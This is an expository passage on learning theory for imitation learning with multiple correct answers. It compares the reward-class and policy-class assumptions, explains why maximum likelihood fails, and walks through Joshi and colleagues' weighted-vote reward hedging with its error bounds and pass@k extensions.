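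The developer still has to choose $\mathcal{R}$ in advance, and can't include every reward function, because the examples would then give no information about new questions.

Restricting the reward is an older idea in imitation learning. In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a situation, with unknown weights. Joshi and colleagues show that a finite class of reward functions is a special case of this assumption and apply the idea to answering questions.

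### What the assumption leaves free

Suppose 100 questions have three correct answers each, and a single reward function identifies them. A demonstrator who is always right can choose among the three in any way. Even if we count only the policies that pick uniformly from some of the correct answers, each question has seven possibilities (three single answers, three pairs and the full set), so there are $7^{100}$ such policies, or about $3 \times 10^{84}$. All of them have a value of 1 under the same reward function.

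For this policy class, $\log|\Pi|$ is 195, while $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is 0. That is manageable, but $\log|\Pi|$ grows by 1.95 with every new question. With a million questions and 10,000 demonstrations, the standard bound on the error rate is about 389, far above the maximum of 1. $\log|\Pi|$ also grows with the number of correct answers. Twenty correct answers allow $2^{20}-1$ subsets, so each question adds 13.9. The demonstrator also need not choose uniformly. Choosing any probabilities for three answers takes two adjustable numbers per question, so the full set of always-correct policies is infinite even for one question.

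Joshi and colleagues write $\Pi_{\mathcal{R}}$ for the set of all policies that are optimal under at least one reward function in $\mathcal{R}$. An optimal demonstrator must be in $\Pi_{\mathcal{R}}$, so assuming a reward class also implies a demonstrator class. However, this demonstrator class is so large that the guarantee for maximum likelihood is vacuous.

### In what sense it is the weaker assumption

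The implication in the other direction costs nothing. Suppose an optimal demonstrator belongs to a small policy class $\Pi$. For each policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$, define a reward function that accepts exactly the answers $\pi$ might give:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(y \mid x) > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each policy yields one such function, so the new reward class is no larger than $\Pi$. It can be smaller, because policies with the same possible answers yield the same function.

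The true reward function may be missing from the new class, but this does no harm. For example, if $\Pi$ contains only "always answer 11" and "always answer 13", the new reward functions are "only 11 is correct" and "only 13 is correct", and neither accepts all four primes. Suppose a learner has a value of at least $1-\varepsilon$ under the reward function built from the demonstrator's policy. Then at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of its answers are ones the demonstrator might give. An optimal demonstrator gives only answers with the highest attainable reward, so the learner's value under the true reward function is at most $\varepsilon$ below optimal. Any method that learns from optimal demonstrations whenever the reward class is small therefore also works whenever the policy class is small, with the same number of demonstrations.

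A small reward class doesn't yield a small policy class, because a single rule for which answers to the prime question are correct allows every possible habit of choosing among them. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to tasks with several steps. In these tasks, a policy class that contains an optimal expert yields an equally small class of functions that score each action in each situation, but a small class of scoring functions doesn't yield an equally small policy class.

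In their abstract, Joshi and colleagues state without conditions that the reward class assumption is strictly weaker. In the body of the paper, they limit the claim to optimal demonstrators, and the proof needs that limit. Suppose the demonstrator answers the prime question with 17 in 60 per cent of cases and with 15 in the rest. The constructed reward function accepts both answers, so a learner that always answers 15 has a value of 1 under it. But that learner is never right, while the demonstrator is right 60 per cent of the time.

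When the demonstrator is imperfect, the policy class can even be smaller than the reward class. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, each with a first and a second candidate answer, exactly one of which is correct, with no pattern to which. The demonstrator picks the first candidate 60 per cent of the time on every question. A policy class with one member contains this demonstrator, and a learner that copies it scores as well as it does. A reward class sure to contain the true reward function needs $2^{10{,}000}$ members. The sizes below are those of the smallest classes sure to contain the true reward function or the demonstrator for 10,000 questions.

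| Task and demonstrator | $\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert$ | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Name one of four primes; always right, by an arbitrary habit | 0 | 13,863 |
| Give the year a bridge opened, out of 100 plausible years; always right | 46,052 | 46,052 |
| Choose between two candidates; picks the first 60 per cent of the time | 6,931 | 0 |

In the middle row each question has only one correct answer, so the new assumption gains nothing.

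Requiring the demonstrator to be optimal also excludes a language model that samples from its full distribution, unless every text is correct. Such a model gives every text a positive probability, so it will sometimes write a wrong answer, and the reward function built from it accepts every text. The comparison still covers a demonstrator that always writes its most probable token, or samples only from the few most probable ones, as long as all its answers are right.

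Imperfect demonstrators make learning slower under the reward class assumption too. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, give an example with one question and two answers, $a$ and $b$. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+2\varepsilon$. A learner that picks at random falls $2\varepsilon$ short of the demonstrator's accuracy, so to do better it has to work out which answer the demonstrator gives more often. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the demonstrator is correct 52 per cent of the time, and it takes about 1,700 demonstrations for the more frequent answer in the sample to be the correct one with 95 per cent probability. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, it takes about 170,000.

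Chakraborty and Ma prove that, for a learner that gives one answer, the required number of demonstrations includes a term proportional to $\Delta/\varepsilon^2$, where $\Delta$ is the most by which the demonstrator may fall short of the best possible value. Maximum likelihood has the same kind of slow term under its own assumption, so neither assumption has the advantage on this point.

### Maximum likelihood over all policies that might be right

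A learner could still use maximum likelihood when only $\mathcal{R}$ is known, but it would need a policy class to search. Joshi and colleagues examine two natural choices of class and show that both can fail, even when the demonstrator is always right and $\mathcal{R}$ has only two members.

One choice is $\Pi_{\mathcal{R}}$, which is sure to contain the demonstrator. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and that only 0 is correct under the reward function $r_0$, while both are correct under $r_{01}$. For instance, 0 might be the answer to a physics problem with its units and 1 the same answer without them, when it is unknown whether units are required. If they are, the demonstrator always answers 0, and every example is consistent with both reward functions.

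The policy that answers 0 to every question in the examples and 1 to every other question is in $\Pi_{\mathcal{R}}$, because it is always right under $r_{01}$. The log loss depends only on the questions in the examples, so this policy's loss is zero, the lowest possible. It is therefore a maximum likelihood policy, although it is wrong on every new question. If there are 100,000 equally likely questions and 1,000 demonstrations, it is right at most 1 per cent of the time.

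Joshi and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of demonstrations $m$. For every $m$ and every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a distribution of questions under which some maximum likelihood policy has a value of at most $\varepsilon$. The distribution depends on $m$, because the number of questions must be much larger than the number of demonstrations. With 100,000 questions and many millions of demonstrations, the learner would see nearly every question and could answer from memory.

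When each question has exactly one correct answer, a rule from a small class that gives the right answer in every one of many examples is probably right on nearly all new questions too. When a question has several correct answers, an example shows that one answer is correct but doesn't show which others are wrong, so a rule that also accepts wrong answers can fit any number of examples.

A wrong rule can fit every demonstration without accepting more answers than the true rule. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answers to every question are 1 and 2, a rival rule accepts 2 and 3, and the demonstrator always answers 2. The rival rule fits all the demonstrations, but a learner that follows it and answers 3 is always wrong.

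### Maximum likelihood over uniform policies

The first choice fails because $\Pi_{\mathcal{R}}$ is too large. One can make the class as small as $\mathcal{R}$ by keeping one policy for each reward function, the one that picks uniformly among the answers that are correct under that function. This fixes the units example, because the policy for $r_0$ always answers 0 and so gives each example a probability of 1, whereas the policy for $r_{01}$ gives each example a probability of ½. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the policy that always includes the units. But most demonstrators don't choose uniformly, so the class may no longer contain the demonstrator.

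Joshi and colleagues construct a failure that needs only one question. With the error rate set at 90 per cent, it has 20 possible answers:

- The true reward function accepts 11 of them, $y^*$ and $b_1, \dots, b_{10}$.
- A rival reward function accepts 10 of them, $y^*$ and $a_1, \dots, a_9$.
- The demonstrator always answers $y^*$.

The policy that matches the truth gives $y^*$ a probability of 1/11, and the rival's policy gives it 1/10. After $m$ demonstrations, the likelihoods are $(1/11)^m$ and $(1/10)^m$. The rival's likelihood is higher from the first demonstration, and after 100 it is nearly 14,000 times as large. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the rival's policy, which answers $y^*$ 10 per cent of the time and otherwise gives one of the $a$'s, all of which are wrong.

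Every example contains the same question with the same answer, and a learner that repeated that answer would always be right. There is no tie this time, and no new question to generalise to. The result gets worse as the sets of accepted answers grow. If the rival accepts $s$ answers and the true reward function accepts $s+1$, with one answer in common, maximum likelihood is right with probability $1/s$.

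A more robust measure of distance doesn't solve this. The squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is 1.368 for the rival's policy and 1.397 for the correct policy, so the wrong policy is closer. The ρ-estimator, which tolerates a demonstrator outside the policy class much better than maximum likelihood does, would also pick the rival.

The example depends on a demonstrator who always gives the one shared answer. If the demonstrator ever gives one of the $b$'s, the rival's likelihood drops to zero. If the demonstrator does so 1 per cent of the time, the probability that the rival has not been ruled out is 0.37 after 100 demonstrations and 0.00004 after 1,000. Real writers do have strong preferences among correct answers, but the example needs a preference that has almost no exceptions and happens to match the overlap between two rules.

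### The guarantee that survives

Maximum likelihood over uniform policies is never completely wrong for long. Let $\kappa$ be the largest number of answers that any reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ counts as correct for any question. Joshi and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is optimal and

$$m \ge \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}| + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted policy gives some correct answer a probability of at least $1/\kappa$, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. For a million reward functions, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes about 1,700 demonstrations.

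The proof is another union bound. The uniform policy for the true reward function gives every demonstration a positive probability, so the maximum likelihood policy must too, which means that its reward function accepts every demonstrated answer. Suppose a reward function shares no correct answers with the true one on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. It rejects each demonstrated answer with probability greater than $\varepsilon$, so it accepts all $m$ with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The probability that any such function in $\mathcal{R}$ accepts all $m$ is therefore at most $|\mathcal{R}|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which is no more than $\delta$ for the stated $m$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's reward function shares at least one correct answer with the true one on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of questions, and the policy, being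 uniform, gives each such answer a probability of at least $1/\kappa$.

In the 20-answer example, $\kappa$ is 11, so the guaranteed probability of a correct answer is at least 0.09. The actual probability is 0.10, so the bound is nearly tight. A probability of 0.10 may be enough for someone who can check answers, because 29 independent samples would include a correct one 95 per cent of the time. Joshi and colleagues suggest that feedback on the model's own answers might turn this kind of coverage into a reliable policy, but they leave the details open.

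The guarantee is useless for long answers. An essay with 100 places where either of two words would do has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, acceptable versions. Joshi and colleagues also point out that $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the length of an essay, even if the language varies very little. The bound concerns a single shared answer, so the fitted policy may do far better if the two sets share many answers, but the assumption doesn't ensure that they do. $\Pi_{\mathcal{R}}$ lacks even this guarantee, since the failing policy in the units example assigns zero probability to correct answers to new questions.

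### Whether these failures bear on fine-tuning

One can object that the units example depends on bad luck. The policy that always answers 0 also has zero loss, so Joshi and colleagues claim only that *some* maximum likelihood policy fails. A real network that had seen only answers with units would almost certainly keep including them. To leave them out, it would have to memorise the training questions and reverse its behaviour on all others.

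That is true, but the log loss doesn't favour the sensible policy, because both policies have the same loss. Some other rule has to break the tie, and that rule needs its own justification. A natural rule is to choose the reward function that accepts the fewest answers. This works whenever one set of correct answers contains the other, because every answer in the smaller set is then correct under both reward functions, but it can fail when the sets only overlap. Maximum likelihood over uniform policies in effect applies this rule, and in the 20-answer example it selects the rival. In the example from Hanneke and colleagues, the two sets have the same size, so the rule doesn't break the tie. It is safer to prefer answers accepted by many of the reward functions still consistent with the demonstrations, and Joshi and colleagues build on this idea to get a learner whose sample complexity grows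 with $\log|\mathcal{R}|$. But such a learner uses the reward functions to choose its answers, so the likelihood no longer determines what it does on new questions.

Another objection to the 20-answer example is that nobody fine-tunes a model to choose uniformly among correct answers. A language model can learn to give one answer nearly always, so after training on these demonstrations it would put almost all its probability on $y^*$ and be right almost all the time. I think this objection is largely right about practice. The example rules out one natural way to shrink the policy class to the size of $\mathcal{R}$, and the units example shows what can go wrong without shrinking it. Neither example proves that maximum likelihood would fail over every policy class derived from $\mathcal{R}$.

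The most serious objection is that fine-tuned models do answer new questions well. One can appeal to pretraining, as with the loose bounds for large networks, and say that the failing policies are far from any that training would find.

However, explaining the success of fine-tuning by closeness to the pretrained model brings back an assumption about policies. Closeness gives a guarantee only with a further premise, for instance that the demonstrator's policy is also near that model, which is the demonstrator class assumption again. The reward class assumption alone doesn't explain why fine-tuning succeeds.

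However, the premise about policies can be weaker than the old one. Suppose that a pretrained model already separates primes from other numbers, and that fine-tuning can only change how it divides its probability among the primes. Trained on the habitual demonstrator's answers, the model won't learn the habit, but it will spread its probability over the four primes and be right every time. Maximum likelihood succeeds even though the demonstrator is outside the class, because every policy the learner might pick is good. This kind of assumption relates the learner's policies to the reward function and doesn't restrict the demonstrator. It may well be close to the truth for questions that pretraining covers thoroughly. It would be least plausible where the examples are supposed to teach a new standard of correctness, such as a house style for legal advice, because the pretrained model can't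 have learned that standard in advance.

Joshi and colleagues treat the role of pretraining as an open problem. A developer starts with a pretrained policy, and how to turn it into a class of reward functions isn't obvious.

### How to measure the simplicity of a rule

For a finite class, $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is a sufficient measure. But if the reward function is a neural network with a billion weights, counting the possible weight settings gives the same enormous number as it does for a policy network of that size. The new assumption helps only if a much smaller network can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, or if the developer can rule out most settings in advance.

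For infinite classes, a rule can be easy to learn from one kind of information but impossible to learn from demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues compare demonstrations with *full sets*, where the learner sees every correct answer to each training question. In one of their examples, each question has three possible answers. Most rules in the class accept answer 1 and either 2 or 3 to every question, and the choice between 2 and 3 varies arbitrarily from question to question. One other rule accepts only 2 and 3 to every question.

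A learner that sees the full set of correct answers to a single question can tell whether the exceptional rule applies, and is then always right if it answers 2 when the rule applies and 1 when it doesn't. But a demonstrator can choose never to answer 1. The examples are then a patternless series of 2s and 3s, which fits both the exceptional rule and one of the others. On a new question, answering 1 is wrong under the exceptional rule, and guessing between 2 and 3 is wrong half the time under the other rule. The best compromise is to answer 1 a third of the time and otherwise guess between 2 and 3, which gives an error rate of one third on new questions under either rule. Further demonstrations reduce the overall error rate only by making new questions rarer.

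This is consistent with the claim that a small $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is enough, because the class contains a rule for every way of assigning 2 or 3 to the questions and is therefore huge. But it shows that whether a class is easy to learn from full sets of correct answers is the wrong test. Hanneke and colleagues find the right one for the case where no question has more than $\ell$ correct answers. They combine up to $\ell+1$ rules at a time and count an answer as correct only if it is correct under every rule in the combination. The original class is learnable from optimal demonstrations exactly when the class of these combinations is learnable from full sets. This is because an answer that is correct under several rules is a valid demonstration for each of them. If the demonstrator gives only such answers, the learner can't tell the rules apart and has to do well under all of them at once.

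Hanneke and colleagues show that for some infinite classes, even learnable ones, the number of demonstrations must grow as $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $\ell$ is the number of correct answers per question. With three correct answers, cutting the error rate to a tenth of its value can then take a thousand times as many demonstrations, compared with ten times as many for a finite class. In natural language the number of correct answers has no useful upper limit, and for that case they prove that no measure of complexity that depends only on the finite parts of a class can separate the learnable classes from the rest. The theory for finite classes is therefore much more encouraging than the theory for infinite ones, and it isn't clear which is the better guide to a neural network, whose class is finite only because computers round its weights.

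The assumption is also not enough on its own when the model acts in a world it doesn't fully know. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the learner knows the reward function exactly. For example, there might be 10,000 rooms, each with two doors, one of which leads to a prize. The learner knows what the prize is worth but not which door leads to it. Even if it can try doors and ask the expert, the number of attempts it needs grows in proportion to the number of rooms divided by $\varepsilon$, because the reward function identifies the good outcomes but not the actions that lead to them.

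This difficulty arises when a language model operates unfamiliar software, but not when it writes a single reply. Joshi and colleagues' extension to unknown deterministic transitions doesn't remove the difficulty, because each member of their class must then describe the environment's responses as well as the reward. In the example with the doors, that class is very large even though the reward function is known.

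### Proofs, code, essays and advice

Formal proofs fit the assumption best. In a language such as Lean, the same program checks every step of every proof, so the developer can take this checker as the only member of $\mathcal{R}$, which makes $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ equal to 0. In principle, the learner could then find a proof without demonstrations by trying texts until the checker accepts one, but this would take far too long. The reward class assumption limits how many examples a learner needs, but not how much computation it takes to find a correct answer. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose fit the assumption less well, because full credit also depends on conventions about which steps the writer may skip.

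For code, a set of tests serves as the checker, but tests are usually incomplete. Suppose ten further requirements might matter, such as handling empty inputs or avoiding a slow method, and the developer doesn't know which of them do. That gives $2^{10}$ possible reward functions, so $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is only about 6.9. A careful programmer's demonstrations may satisfy all ten requirements without revealing which ones matter, but the learner can still succeed by satisfying all ten. A harder problem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification, so a rule that takes one sentence to state may be impossible for any network to compute.

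How simple correctness is to describe depends on what the developer takes as given. Suppose essays are marked on an unknown selection from 20 yes-or-no criteria. There are $2^{20}$ possible marking schemes, so $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is 13.9, while the number of acceptable essays is astronomical. Describing correctness should then be much easier than describing a writer. But this calculation assumes a known procedure for checking each criterion, such as whether the argument is coherent. If the learner has to work out from the examples what counts as coherent, the class must include every candidate definition, and expressing them may require a large network.

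For essays, the demonstrator is also unlikely to be optimal, because few writers produce the best possible essay. If a writer's essays earn a reward of 0.8 and the best attainable reward is 1, then $\Delta$ is 0.2. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the slow term $\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ is 2,000, compared with 100 for $1/\varepsilon$. The comparison between the two assumptions holds only for optimal demonstrators, so nobody has shown that the reward class assumption is weaker here.

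When the examples are advice, they may fit more than one rule for which answers are good. Suppose people ask which of three savings plans to choose, without describing their circumstances. Plans 1 and 2 are both good for two-thirds of them, and only plan 3 is good for the rest. The advisers who write the examples know each person's circumstances and pick a good plan at random, so each plan appears in a third of the examples. The examples would look the same if plan 1 or plan 2 were instead the only good plan for a third of people, and the other two plans were both good for everyone else.

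In each case, the best fixed recommendation is right two-thirds of the time. But a learner can't tell the cases apart, so across all three it can do no better than picking a plan at random, which is right five-ninths of the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove the corresponding result for three answers and the rules {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. If the correct answers may depart from these rules, every learner can fall at least one-ninth short of the best rule, however many demonstrations it sees. A reward class can therefore be misspecified, just as a policy class can. Here the developer could fix this by adding each person's circumstances to the question, so that one reward function could again cover everyone. The class $\mathcal{R}$ would then have to cover all the ways those circumstances might matter.

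## Learning to answer well without copying the demonstrator

A learner that knows only the reward class $\mathcal{R}$ can use *reward hedging*, which looks for answers that score well under every reward function still plausible, without deciding which one is true. If the demonstrator always answers correctly, Joshi and colleagues' version needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log|\mathcal{R}|$, regardless of how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

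In each round of their method, the learner reads a question, answers it and then sees the demonstrator's answer, but never finds out whether its own answer was correct. The goal is to make few mistakes in total, even if an opponent picks the questions and demonstrations to cause as many as possible. To begin with, suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the demonstrator is always right.

### Majority vote

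A simple rule is to discard every reward function that rejects a demonstrated answer, then give the answer that the largest number of remaining functions accept. If all of them accept the same answer, the rule picks it and can't be wrong. If no answer is acceptable to all of them, at least one must reject whatever the demonstrator writes, and the learner discards that function. Each mistake therefore removes at least one reward function, so the rule makes at most $|\mathcal{R}|-1$ mistakes.

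For a class of a million reward functions, that allows nearly a million mistakes. Joshi and colleagues show that the rule can do this badly, because for every $d$ it makes at least $d-1$ mistakes on some class of $2d$ reward functions.

This can happen with a class of 1,024 reward functions. Every question has two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, and the true reward function accepts only $b$. On each question, a different pair of wrong reward functions accepts only $a$, and all the others accept both answers. In the first round, $a$ gets 1,023 votes and $b$ gets 1,022, so the learner wrongly answers $a$. The demonstrator answers $b$, which eliminates only two reward functions. In the next round, $a$ wins by 1,021 votes to 1,020, and the learner is wrong again. By the time only two reward functions remain, the learner has made 511 mistakes. Each time, $a$ won by one vote, and the learner never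 increased the weight of the true reward function's vote.

### The weighted vote

To fix this, Joshi and colleagues give each reward function a weight, which starts at 1. The learner picks the answer with the largest total weight among the reward functions that accept it. After seeing the demonstration, it updates each weight as follows:

- If the reward function rejects the demonstration, its weight becomes 0.
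- If it accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer, its weight doubles.
- If it accepts both, its weight stays the same.

Suppose three reward functions accept {a}, {a, b} and {b} on some question. At first, $a$ and $b$ both have a total weight of 2. Say the learner breaks the tie by answering $a$, and the demonstrator answers $b$.

| Answers accepted | Old weight | Accepts the demonstration, $b$ | Accepts the learner's answer, $a$ | New weight |
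|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | no | yes | 0 |
| {a, b} | 1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| {b} | 1 | yes | no | 2 |

If the same question comes up again, $b$ has a total weight of 3 and $a$ has 1. The learner answers $b$, which is correct under both remaining reward functions.

The proof that this rule makes few mistakes has two steps. The first is to show that the total weight never increases. In any round, let $A$ be the total weight of the reward functions that accept the demonstration but reject the learner's answer, $B$ the total weight of those that accept the learner's answer but reject the demonstration, and $C$ the total weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the answer with the largest vote, so $B + C \ge A + C$, and therefore $A \le B$. Doubling adds $A$ to the total weight, and setting weights to zero removes at least $B$, so the total never exceeds its starting value, $|\mathcal{R}|$.

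The second step follows the true reward function. It accepts every demonstration, so its weight never becomes zero. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the true reward function rejects the learner's answer and its weight doubles. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the total, so

$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|.$$

With 1,024 reward functions, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, and with a million it makes at most 19. In the example where majority vote makes 511 mistakes, the weighted rule makes at most two. The first mistake raises the true reward function's weight to 2, which ties the later votes. If the learner breaks a tie wrongly, the weight rises to 4 and $b$ wins every later vote.

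### What the weights mean

The learner can double a weight without knowing whether it made a mistake, because each weight depends only on what would follow if a given reward function were the true one. For each reward function that hasn't been ruled out, the weight is 2 raised to the number of mistakes the learner would have made in that case. The vote therefore gives the most influence to the reward functions under which the learner has done worst so far, which keeps its record from becoming very bad under any of them.

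The weights are not probabilities. In the run above, {b} has weight 2 and {a, b} has weight 1, but this doesn't mean that {b} is twice as likely to be the set of correct answers, since the demonstration fits both equally well. If the demonstrator always answers $b$, no number of demonstrations will show which set is the right one, but the learner can still answer $b$ because it is in both sets.

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, by contrast, finds a reward function that explains the demonstrator's behaviour, then chooses the best answers under that function. If it settled on a function that accepts {a, b} when only $b$ is correct, it could keep answering $a$ and always be wrong. Joshi and colleagues argue that demonstrations alone can't identify a suitable reward function in this setting, even when the class is small. Hedging also avoids the failures of maximum likelihood in the units example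 and the 20-answer example, because in each one both reward functions accept a common answer, which wins the vote before the learner has seen any demonstrations.

### A policy for new questions

The bound counts mistakes on a sequence of questions, but a developer wants a policy for questions outside the examples. Joshi and colleagues obtain one with a standard method, *online-to-batch conversion*. The learner goes through the $m$ examples once and saves a copy of its current rule before each example. To answer a new question, it picks one of the $m$ saved copies at random and gives that copy's answer.

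Each copy was fixed before its example arrived, and that example's question is an independent draw from $\mathcal{D}$. The copy's chance of a mistake on it is therefore the same as its error rate on new questions. Adding these chances over all the copies gives the expected number of mistakes in the whole pass, which is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$. A copy picked at random therefore has an expected error rate of at most

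$$\frac{\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|}{m}.$$

For a million reward functions and 10,000 demonstrations, this is 0.2 per cent. Because an unlucky set of examples could give a worse result, Joshi and colleagues also prove that the error rate is at most

$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With the same numbers and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 2.7 per cent. The corresponding guarantee for maximum likelihood over a million policies was 1.05 per cent, so hedging has worse constants, but the error shrinks at the same rate. The random choice among copies is part of the guarantee, since the bound concerns their average and doesn't show that the last copy is better than the others.

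The bound doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or how many are correct. An essay question with $10^{30}$ acceptable answers needs no more demonstrations than the prime question if the reward classes are the same size. Unlike the proof for maximum likelihood, the proof of this bound doesn't require the demonstrator to follow a fixed policy, as long as every demonstrated answer is correct and the questions are drawn independently.

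### Demonstrators who make mistakes

If the demonstrator sometimes errs, one wrong demonstration can eliminate the true reward function for good. Joshi and colleagues therefore use a gentler update for imperfect demonstrators. For a reward function $r$, let $u$ be the *shortfall* of the learner's answer, which is the best attainable reward on the question minus the reward that the answer earns under $r$. Let $v$ be the shortfall of the demonstrator's answer. The new weight is

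$$w(r)\,(1+\gamma)^{u}\,(1-\gamma)^{v},$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size that the developer chooses. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives back the original rule for 0-1 rewards. With $\gamma = ½$, the weights in the three-function example go from 1, 1, 1 to 0.5, 1, 1.5, so the first reward function loses influence but can recover later.

The total weight still can't increase. For shortfalls between 0 and 1, the factor $(1+\gamma)^u(1-\gamma)^v$ is at most $1 + \gamma(u-v)$. The learner picks the answer with the highest weighted reward, so the weighted average of $u - v$ is never positive. Following a single reward function's weight, as before, leads to a bound on $L_r$, the learner's total shortfall under $r$, in terms of $D_r$, the demonstrator's total shortfall. For $\gamma$ up to ½,

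$$L_r \le (1+2\gamma)\,D_r + \frac{\log_2|\mathcal{R}|}{\gamma} \qquad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}.$$

Suppose the demonstrator makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 questions and there are a million reward functions. With a step size of $\gamma = 0.3$, the learner makes at most 226 mistakes. A step size of 0.1 raises the limit to 319, because the learner adapts too slowly, and a step size of 0.5 raises it to 240, because each wrong demonstration does more damage.

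The best step size depends on how good the demonstrator is, so the developer has to set an upper limit $\Delta$ on the demonstrator's average shortfall in advance. After conversion to a policy, the loss of value relative to the demonstrator is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{m}.$$

The number of demonstrations needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ thus grows as $1/\varepsilon$ for an optimal demonstrator and as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an arbitrary one. A developer who knows nothing about the demonstrator can set $\Delta$ to 1, but the slower rate then applies.

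### Hedging as a game

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, described learning from an expert as a game between two players. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the reward function to make the learner look as bad as possible compared with the expert. For question answering with a finite reward class, the learner's best result in this game is

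$$v^* = \max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big[ V_r(\pi) - V_r(\tilde\pi) \big],$$

where $V_r$ is the value under reward function $r$.

This number is never negative. If both players may randomise, John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the result is the same when the opponent moves first. After the opponent commits to a mixture of reward functions, the learner can choose the best policy for that mixture, which scores at least as well as the expert. So there is always a policy that is at least as good as the expert's under every reward function.

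The learner can even do better than the expert. Suppose one reward function accepts answers $a$ and $c$, another accepts $b$ and $c$, and the expert picks $a$ or $b$ at random. The expert's value is ½ under both reward functions, but a learner that always answers $c$ has a value of 1 under both. An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng aimed to match the expert's average scores on every feature of the reward. Syed and Schapire point out that a learner that does this will do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. In this example, it would be right only half the time.

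Syed and Schapire start with equal weights on the features that make up the reward. In each round, they compute the best policy for the current weighted reward, then reduce the weights of the features on which that policy does well compared with the expert. The final policy is a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds grows as $\log k$ for $k$ features, compared with $k \log k$ in the guarantee for the earlier method. The method can also run without an expert, and then it searches for the policy with the best worst-case reward.

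To apply this method to a finite reward class, Joshi and colleagues treat each reward function as one feature. The two algorithms are then very similar. The main difference is that Syed and Schapire estimate each new policy's value under every reward function, which takes many passes through the data, while Joshi and colleagues need only one pass. Syed and Schapire's older method is more general in that it covers tasks with several steps in which chance affects what happens next, but its basic version requires the learner to know the probabilities involved.

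The algorithm in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) repeatedly adjusts the policy, whereas the other two adjust weights on reward functions. Joshi and colleagues believe that one can adapt the guarantees of both earlier methods to question answering, with the following results.

| Method | What it reweights | Growth in demonstrations needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ |
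|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Reward functions | $1/\varepsilon$ if the demonstrator is optimal, $1/\varepsilon^2$ in general |
| Syed and Schapire | Reward functions | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Moulin and colleagues | Policies | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |

Reducing the loss to a tenth thus takes 10 times as many demonstrations at the fastest of these rates and 10,000 times as many at the slowest. The number required by Moulin and colleagues' method is also proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible answers. This logarithm is about 5,800 for answers of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. It is unclear whether a method that adjusts policies can avoid this factor. These requirements are upper bounds, so the older methods may need less data.

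### Returning several answers

A system can sometimes return several answers and let someone choose among them. A writer may want to see several drafts, and a programmer can test several programs. The *pass@k* measure scores such a system by the best of its $k$ answers.

For optimal demonstrators, Joshi and colleagues adapt the weighted vote so that the learner chooses its $k$ answers one at a time, counting only the votes of reward functions that reject every answer chosen so far. After seeing the demonstration, the learner gives zero weight to reward functions that reject it. If a reward function accepts the demonstration but rejects all $k$ of the learner's answers, the learner multiplies its weight by $k+1$ instead of 2.

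The larger multiplier is safe because the learner could have picked the demonstrated answer at any of the $k$ steps. Let $A$ be the total weight that the learner is about to multiply. Each pick must have added at least $A$ in weight from reward functions that reject the demonstration, or the learner would have picked the demonstrated answer instead. The update therefore removes at least $kA$ and adds exactly $kA$, so the total weight does not grow. If a mistake now means that all $k$ answers are wrong, the learner makes at most $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes. For 1,024 reward functions, this bound is 10 mistakes with one answer, 5 with three and 2 with 31. Joshi and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

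The benefit is much larger when the demonstrator is imperfect. Chakraborty and Ma show that returning two or more answers reduces the number of demonstrations needed from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order $1/\varepsilon$, however bad the demonstrator is. In their example with two possible answers, the demonstrator is right 52 per cent of the time. A learner that gives one answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to tell which answer the demonstrator favours, while a learner that gives both needs none, because one of them must be correct.

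For $k \ge 2$, their method loses at most $\varepsilon$ relative to the demonstrator, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of demonstrations is at least

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{3\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\log k} + 3\log\frac{1}{\delta} + 1\right).$$

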